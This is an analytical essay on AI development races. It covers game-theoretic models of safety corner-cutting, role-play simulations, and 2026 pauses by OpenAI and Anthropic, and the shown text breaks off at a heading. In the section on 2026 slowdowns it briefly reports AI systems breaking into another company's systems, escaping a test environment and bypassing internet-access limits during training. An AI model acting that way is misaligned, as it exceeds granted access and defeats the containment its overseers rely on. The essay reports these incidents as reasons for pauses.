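Adding teams usually raises the danger, partly because the best team then tends to have a closer rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

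Surprisingly, the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team in that position could easily cause a disaster by taking risks in a race it would have won without them. Teams take more risks when they learn that they are weak or that a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to knowing this little, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

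This result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which models two states developing a dangerous military technology. A number m, the decisiveness of the race, determines how reliably better performance leads to victory. If one state's performance is 0.2 ahead of the other's, its chance of winning is 55 percent when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 5 and 98 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

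More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When decisiveness (m) is close to zero, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chance of winning, so both states choose full safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. Most new frontier models build on earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness, but a search for a new route to superintelligence might be much less predictable.

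Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes states safer. If two states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to cut corners, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above that. States that don't know their own capability are still at least as safe as states that know only their own.

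Emery-Xu and colleagues offer mixed historical evidence that competition lowers safety. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this race. But the case shows only that a state built more weapons, not that it built them less carefully, and they themselves distinguish races to accumulate arms from races to develop new technology.

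The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing key results. By 1942, the United States could forecast accurately how long the work would take. It then spent heavily on development and went ahead with the Trinity test. Calculations had shown that a bomb was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues worried that it could until after the test.

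Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster, for example through its own risky tests. Each state then benefits less from its own care, because part of its safety work protects a rival's win. In their simplest case, in which neither state knows any capabilities, safety can fall to 55 percent of its level when only the winner can cause a disaster, if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9. Similarly, a state chooses a lower level of safety when its rival is indifferent to disaster.

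### When carelessness pays for everyone

Competitors who cut corners on safety do not always leave each other worse off. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which developers must complete a number of steps to win a large prize. A safe developer completes one step per round. An unsafe developer completes s steps per round, where s is more than 1, but with probability p it causes a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Developers who finish together share the prize.

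*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the payoffs to developers in a race. The table shows the average payoff per round to the developer named on the left, for a race of 100 steps with a prize of 10,000, in which unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
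| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 150 × (1 − p) | 75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe developers finish after 100 rounds and share the prize, so each earns 50 per round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival finishes after about 67 rounds and, if there is no disaster, takes the whole prize, or 150 per round. Two unsafe developers also finish after about 67 rounds but share the prize. The table leaves out the full model's smaller payments. In each round the developers share some sales income in proportion to their speed, safe developers pay for their precautions, and an unsafe developer may lose that round's sales if someone exposes it.

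Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if 75(1 − p) is greater than 50, so p must be below 1/3. In general, this boundary is 1 − 1/s. Below it, both developers prefer racing, so there is no dilemma between them.

Han and colleagues then ask which behaviour spreads through a population of 100 developers who tend to copy those with higher payoffs. Safe developers have the advantage if they earn more on average than unsafe ones against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe developer averages 25 against this mix and an unsafe one averages 112.5(1 − p), so safe behaviour spreads if p is above 78 percent. The general formula for this threshold is 1 − 1/(3s).

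Developers face a true dilemma only when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. In that range, they would all be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe work spreads anyway. At a risk of 75 percent, 81 percent of the population is unsafe in the long run, while at 90 percent almost nobody is. Between 33 and 67 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one even against a safe rival. Between 67 and 78 percent, it is a trust dilemma, but a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe still does better by being unsafe.

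Retaliation does little to help in a short race. Han and colleagues include developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Against an unsafe rival, such a developer falls behind in the first round and never catches up. If the race takes a million steps, the final prize matters much less than income along the way, and developers who retaliate and those who are always safe both do better. Unsafe developers then make up 13 and 20 percent of the population in the two cases that Han and colleagues illustrate. Abraham and colleagues similarly find, in the RAND paper, that the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer.

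Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that when the prize is distant and the risk is low, developers may instead be more cautious than is good for them as a group. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, therefore warns that penalizing all unsafe work could suppress useful innovation where the risk is low.

But this warning is based only on the developers' own payoffs. In these models, careless developers lose their gains in a disaster, and nobody else is harmed. Suppose instead that a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize. With two developers working 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe work would then be worse for society at any risk above 3 percent, instead of 33 percent. The public would therefore face a serious dilemma in most of the region where the developers have none.

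Adding developers widens the range of conditions in which unsafe work spreads, because one careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones. The pattern of competition also matters. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated uneven networks, in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. These networks made unsafe work less common in almost all the conditions tested, whereas a regular grid made hardly any difference. The result may have little bearing on frontier AI development, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

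### When capability gets ahead of safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for pacing the frontier of AI development, and the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies that care only about profit would pace development without government intervention.

In the model, two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability grows with the work it does. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk can grow as the firm's capability gets further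 above the threshold. Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's increases. If both firms race, their profits grow at rate α − β. The effective hazard summarises the danger of a race in one number. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes.

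| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing, but not permanent pacing |
| between the two cutoffs | racing or pacing |
| above (1 − g)α | pacing, but not constant racing |

The quantity 1 − g is the extra speed from racing instead of pacing. The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth firms get when both race instead of both pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from its own higher speed, with its rival's speed held fixed.

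One example uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. The unit of time is arbitrary, and setting it to 30 years gives a more familiar discount rate of 10 percent a year. Profits then grow by about 3.3 percent a year if both firms race and 1.7 percent if both pace. The lower and upper cutoffs for the disaster rate are also 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year.

Suppose the rate is only 1 percent a year. Racing together adds 1.7 percentage points to profit growth, which outweighs the added risk, so both firms prefer a race to permanent pacing. Either firm can also secure at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does, because a slower rival only increases its profits. The rival therefore cannot threaten it into pacing, since the worst the rival can do is race. Cooperation is impossible at this level of risk because the firms have a common interest in it only when the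 risk is higher.

"Low" here means low compared with the profits. A constant risk of 1.5 percent a year is below the cutoff, yet it adds up to a 36 percent chance of disaster over 30 years. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses.

At intermediate risk, what a firm should do depends on how its rival will behave. Their example sets the effective hazard at 0.9, or about 3 percent a year. Two equally capable firms on the threshold would each get 0.4 from permanent pacing and 0.3448 from racing, measured against their initial rate of profit. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, it gets 0.3448 by racing immediately. If it instead slows to the pace of the threshold until its rival catches up, and then races, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5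 percent less, because it gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, slowing would lead to permanent safety and be worthwhile.

Above the upper cutoff, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that never slows down. A leader at the threshold can keep the danger at zero until its rival catches up, and it values that safety more than the lead it gives up.

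The firms may still face problems if they start late, because capability already above the threshold remains dangerous while they pause for safety to catch up. The pause therefore brings risk as well as lost growth. If safety is far enough behind, the leader races forever even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Faster progress in safety makes cooperation easier. With a constant risk above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example would lower the cutoffs to about 0.7 and 1.3 percent a year. If the risk instead grows as the race goes on, more patient firms also pace more readily.

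These results apply to firms whose profits grow smoothly. The model has no finish line or decisive advantage. A firm that expected such a prize would gain more from its own speed, which would raise both cutoffs. The firms in the model also cannot speed up safety research themselves. In the main version, they see each other's capabilities immediately, and a delay in seeing them makes pacing harder to sustain.

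### How people play the race

The players in these models calculate perfectly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how real people behave. It describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represent two states and two technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, and it can keep either choice secret. The game ends around the time that one or more teams build AI powerful enough to transform society, and a dice roll then typically decides whether that AI is safe.

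When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They emphasised safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in their own work. In most sessions, players publicly criticised others for breaking norms that they were secretly breaking themselves. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research was complete, then carried on in secret.

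States often tried to negotiate near the end of the game. Under time pressure, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides, and hasty agreements often led to defection, followed by cyberattacks or military conflict in the last minutes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw the best chances of a good outcome when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

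The sessions are weak evidence that a race is likely, because the game was designed so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Three of the paper's authors helped to create the game, ran the sessions and judged the results of players' actions. The paper also relies partly on memory, since written reports cover only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players were better informed than most people, and at least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. But many players came from groups already concerned about AI risk, and no real country depended on their decisions.

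The broken agreements are more informative. The rules allowed secret defection and gave each team its own conditions for winning, but they did not force anyone to cheat. But players knew the session was about to end, so they had little reason to protect their reputations. Real leaders would behave the same way only if they believed their reputations would stop mattering once powerful AI arrived.

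### Where the assumptions decide the result

In the formal models, safety falls when cutting corners brings a larger gain. Armstrong and colleagues find that it falls when capability matters less than risk-taking, Emery-Xu and colleagues when the race is more decisive, and Han and colleagues when unsafe work is faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher return on a firm's own progress raises both cutoffs. These results are similar partly because every model includes the assumption that taking care slows development. The effect would be weaker if safety work also made AI systems more useful to customers.

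Armstrong and colleagues find that more enmity always increases the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, pacing can become easier when a rival's progress hurts a firm more. If β rose from 1 to 1.5 in their example and the risk were constant, the lower cutoff would fall from 1.7 to 0.8 percent a year, because a joint race would bring the firms less profit. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot make a deal, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms observe and respond to each other, so their shared losses from racing can give them a reason to cooperate.

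Whether rivals choose only once or can respond to each other over time also explains the conflicting advice about openness. A side that chooses only once can use information about its rival only to decide how hard to compete. If the sides can respond over time, they can also use that information to reward restraint and respond to defection. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could serve this purpose where agreements are possible. Publishing how capable each developer's models are might therefore intensify a race if nothing else changed, but help to end one if the developers had already agreed how to respond.

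The models also disagree about whether being far ahead improves safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large lead makes the leader safer, because the team behind would have to give up too much safety to overtake it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, supports this for rivals that are weak or only moderately hostile, which do not use a risky technology unless they catch up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap increases the risk between bitter enemies. Roussel and colleagues likewise found that a state far behind may race while the leader pauses. A leader that wants to use its lead to improve safety therefore needs to know how far behind its rival is and how much that rival fears losing.

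## Why restraint by one party alone is said to fail

A leader that slows down uses up some of its lead. Many people in industry and government conclude that no company or country should slow down unless its rivals do too. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", a remark quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The full argument has four premises:

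- The rival will keep going.
- The party that restrains itself will lose its lead.
- Losing the lead is worse than the danger that restraint avoids.
- The party's example will not change what the rival does.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If a lead can survive a year's pause, for instance, a government can pause for a year whatever its rival does. The premises can also be partly true, since a rival may continue more slowly and a leader may lose only part of its lead. A premise that holds for a company may also fail for a state.

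### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic acted on this argument in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published set of rules for handling dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as the news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

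If Anthropic is ahead, the new policy still calls for it to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead is gone. So the policy accepts unilateral restraint only up to the size of the lead. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets the same limit for countries. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

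The changed pledge is good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its rivals, but weaker evidence that the belief is true, since Anthropic also profits from being free to continue. The company has other reasons to continue as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on a rival. On his Substack thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, getting rivals to cooperate would not be enough to gain his support.

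### How long a lead lasts

A follower can advance through its own research and by learning from the leader. The economist Li Gan models both in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, learning from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so this source of progress slows as the gap narrows.

In a simplified version, the leader is 100 units of capability ahead. The follower gains 16.7 units a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from borrowing. At that rate, it would cover the 100 units in six months. If the leader now stops completely, the follower closes 69 units in the first six months. By then it is gaining only 7.5 units a month, and it needs another six months to close the remaining 31.

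If the follower's own research moves at a constant speed, the follower catches up in ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month and u is borrowed progress divided by the follower's own progress when the leader stops. With δ at 0.133 and u at 3.9, that is 12 months. In Gan's full model, where research can also speed up as computing power grows and AI helps more, borrowing supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

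The 12 months is an assumption, however, and the 81 percent follows from it. Gan took a typical lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much the follower must be borrowing for both to be true. In the simplified version, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that the follower borrows 94 percent of its progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 percent. Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's capabilities. They illustrate how a lead can last much longer than its length in months suggests if the follower borrows heavily, but they are not evidence that Chinese developers do.

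A leader that slows down without stopping can do better still. It stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, which in Gan's scenario is about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader could keep up that pace using less than 1 percent of its computing power for capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent.

These results apply to a country that trails with far less computing power. They apply much less well to the leading American companies, whose resources are more similar. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, without borrowing anything. By the same formula, a three-month lead would last about two and a half months.

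### How much Chinese developers borrow

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis of the question in terms of computing power. It cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The analysis adds about two months to this gap because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

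The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is larger. Chinese developers can also copy efficiency gains that American ones have already proven, and buy the same training data months later at a much lower price. They also gain some knowledge through theft and blog posts.

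If this is right, China would keep going after an American slowdown, but more slowly. How much of the American lead survived would depend on what was slowed. Limiting computing power, or the use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability requires multiplying computing power, so a company that gives up half its chips falls back by only one doubling. The institute estimates that a sixteenfold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months. Halving American computing power would therefore shorten the lead by a little over three months, and halving it twice would eliminate roughly all of a six- or seven-month lead.

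Holding finished models back for longer before release would sacrifice less of the American lead. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected the opposite in June 2026, after the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. He put Chinese models about nine months behind and predicted that they would start closing the gap immediately. But he was comparing publicly available models, and he also expected American companies' internal models to pull further ahead of their public ones. A company worried about sales has reason to share his concern, but a government worried about military power should care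 more about the internal models.

The evidence behind these estimates is thin. The institute had few experiments to use, among them DeepSeek's work on distilling R1, and the comparison of computing power assumes that Chinese developers do not use their chips much more efficiently than American ones. The estimates also can't confirm Gan's 81 percent, because that figure is a share of the follower's speed, while the institute's half is a share of the leader's advantage. Still, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reached a similar view in November 2025, estimating that America has a tenfold advantage in computing power, worth one to two years. It describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag in models for about ten years while building up chip production and using AI throughout the economy.

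### When slowing down raises the danger

Gan's model also gives some support to the case against unilateral restraint. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get through this period at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Both figures also come from the AI Futures Project. The follower races throughout and accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate.

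The table shows the total chance of catastrophe from either country. The middle column covers the case where neither country is dangerous once one of them finishes, for instance because the winner can stop the other's programme. The last column covers the case where each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own programme.

| What the leader does while the follower races | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger continues until both finish |
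|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Keeps researching at full speed but raises safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power | 57% | 99% |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
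| Uses only older models to do its research | 87% | 97% |

Two of these rules, the risk ceiling and the use of older models, make the world more dangerous than an open race if the first to finish ends the danger. Without a rival, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 65 percent under the ceiling and 68 percent with older models. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable, and this gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems with less safety knowledge. The follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 with older models.

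An early pause that the leader uses for safety research works much better, lowering the risk from 80 to 29 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower it only a little further, to 27 percent. With a period twice as long, the best unilateral pause lowers the risk from 87 to 49 percent. In this scenario, a leader acting alone can get most of the benefit of a one-year agreement, as long as its own success removes the danger from its rival. Otherwise, its pause achieves little, because the follower is still careless.

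By fixing the follower's path in advance, Gan assumed that the follower would keep going and ignore the leader's example. The model can show what happens to the lead and the danger under those two assumptions, but it can't test whether they are true.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 provide some evidence of how rivals react. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by practising tasks) for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned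 run until 28 August.

A second pause followed in September. An agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any evaluation or use that gave them access to tools. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Two months later, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It had paused without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards, and it called for shared limits.

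OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic updated its Fable model on 1 September, four days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and further versions of Fable and Mythos, its most advanced models, on 9 November. Chinese developers also carried on. ChinaTalk's September podcast discussion *ModelTalk* describes Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank". Alibaba distilled American models through 151 million exchanges that month, according to ChinaTalk's analysis.

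Releases are an imperfect measure of what rivals did, because they had trained those models before or during the pauses for their own reasons. No rival is known to have sped up because OpenAI had stopped. OpenAI also stayed in the competition. By November it had GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, according to measurements Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

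On 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. OpenAI had paused after its controls failed, but Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks did not follow an incident, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

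Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and American models are usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay could therefore erase up to half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most a quarter of a six-month lead over China. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the real loss is probably smaller. It also reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied by January.

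Anthropic also introduced a waiting rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Gan modeled a longer version of this rule, in which the leader can use only older models for its research, and it was one of the two rules that raised the total danger. Gan set the lag in months and did not test 14 days, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's experiment. It is more relevant to Amodei's proposal that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, since a law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

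Anthropic told investors in October, in the prospectus for its sale of shares, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, but outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that they saw neither the original date for the training run nor any independent record of the delay. The post accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. The secrecy also limits what the delay can achieve, because a rival that would slow down in response needs to see the restraint first.

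### What the lead is worth

Companies seem able to bear these slowdowns. Anthropic had already held back Mythos from February to June 2026, which Amodei later wrote had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company still raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market debut on record. Investors did not treat the new six-week delay as a disaster either. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the day it announced the delay, though Tech Trenches warns that part of the rise may have come from funds that had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining a major index.

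This evidence covers only short delays by a rich company near the front of the field. A developer with less money might lose customers and staff it could not win back, and a year-long pause would be riskier even for Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

A state's loss is harder to judge because it depends on whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and a temporary lead might not provide one. A follower that overtakes a halted leader has nobody left to borrow from and must rely on its own research. In one version of Gan's scenario, the leader waits 36 months and the follower passes it. The leader then restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Mowshowitz also doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up.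 The leader would suffer lasting harm only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead, for instance through a cyberattack, before the leader recovered.

Governments may have no specific lead in mind, in months, at which they would slow down. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that the figure is undefined because American policymakers' fear of China does not come mainly from measurements of AI models. They also worry about other Chinese strengths, and they often mistake ambitions for achievements or single examples for the whole picture. If this is right, export controls and other measures to widen the lead may never make the United States willing to slow down, and the argument that it must get ahead first could justify delaying regulation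 indefinitely.

Qian's evidence comes partly from conversations, but the pattern fits the public record. Sacks treated a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry, while ChinaTalk treats a similar lead as room to slow down.

### Whether an example spreads

Amodei believes that one company's restraint can change what its rivals do. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors copy it to attract the same employees and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

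Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over the others, staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practice, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks even the best current practice is far from safe enough, and if so, the gains in practice do not justify a faster race to superintelligence. Staying in the lead is also partly unnecessary, since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

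Mowshowitz also questions whether hiring reveals how much recruits value a safety practice. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice as their reason for applying because they think the company likes to hear it, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He expects the effects to be good in most cases, but companies that adopt a practice because of this misunderstanding could drop it when they learn that recruits care less about it than they thought.

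Developers have shown some signs of copying one another. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. In November, OpenAI published measurements of how well its models had learned during pre-training, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He presented them as a first step towards common safety standards, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that OpenAI had now revealed more than Anthropic had.

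These practices burden a company little compared with a long pause, but according to Mowshowitz, neither company has given its evaluators everything the promise implied, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. The slowdowns are harder to interpret. Anthropic announced its delay two months after OpenAI's second pause, but both companies were reacting to the same series of incidents, and neither said it was following the other.

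Hiring and customers have much less influence on Chinese developers. Few researchers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek as they might between Anthropic and OpenAI, so a recruit's reasons for choosing an employer are unlikely to change Chinese practice. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted Anthropic's initiative as a story about safety that strengthens the company's market position. Chinese observers who see American restraint as marketing have little reason to copy it. The centre also considered any arrangement unworkable unless both the United States and China take part.

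### Which premises hold for companies and which for states

Among American companies, the first two premises are the strongest. Competitors kept releasing models while OpenAI paused, and because the companies have similar resources, one with a lead of a few months would lose it by stopping for about that long. The other two premises are weaker, because a company can survive a period in second place and its rivals copy at least the cheaper safety practices. A developer can therefore hold back for weeks, and perhaps for months if it is rich, but a long pause by one company would mostly change who leads.

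For the United States and China, the second premise is the doubtful one. If Chinese developers depend on American work as much as ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress estimate, the United States could slow down considerably and stay ahead. It is unknown how bad falling behind would be, and there is little sign that American restraint alone would lead China to slow down. China has no lead, so it would fall further behind if it slowed down on its own. In Gan's scenario, where the follower is the less careful side, China's restraint would also remove part of the danger that the leader cannot reduce alone.

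## Rewarding those who cooperate

A reward is an additional benefit that a party gets on condition that it restrains itself. It can be money, technology, computing power or access to a market. An offer to let a country keep buying the chips it already buys is not a reward in this sense, because the country is responding to the threat of losing access to them.

### How large a reward has to be

In the running example without a risk of disaster, a state gets 5 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If an outsider pays each state that holds back, the payment must be above 2 to make holding back the better choice when the rival also holds back, because the state gives up 2 by not racing. If the rival races, the state gives up only 1.

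| Payment to each restrained state | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | race | race | prisoner's dilemma |
| between 1 and 2 | race | restrain itself | chicken |
| above 2 | restrain itself | restrain itself | no dilemma |

A penalty on any state that races has the same effect as a reward of the same size. A penalty of 2.1, for instance, lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2.9 and the payoff for mutual racing to −1.1, so restraint is best whatever the other state does. A medium-sized incentive can backfire because it creates a game of chicken, in which each state wants to be the first to commit to racing.

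The danger of AI already gives states some reason for restraint. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, a payment above 0.9 makes restraint the best choice in every case. At 20 percent, the states are in a trust dilemma, and even a small payment lowers the confidence that each needs in the other. A payment of 0.4 halves it, from 44 to 22 percent.

Promises and threats differ much more in what they cost. A reward of 2.1 that persuades both states costs the provider 4.2 each time the states would otherwise start racing, while a threatened penalty of 2.1 that persuades them both costs nothing. Suppose that either incentive persuades a state nine times in ten, and that imposing the penalty costs the punisher as much as it costs the target. The reward, paid only when it works, then costs an average of 1.89 per state, and the threat, carried out only when it fails, costs 0.21. But the threat has this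 advantage only if the target believes it, and a punisher that would lose 2.1 by carrying it out has a reason to back down.

Two states could also reward each other without outside money. Each promises to pay the other 2.1 if the other holds back. If both hold back, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 5 but owes 2.1, which leaves it with only 2.9. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on a state that has just won the race to pay what it owes.

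### Speeding up careful developers

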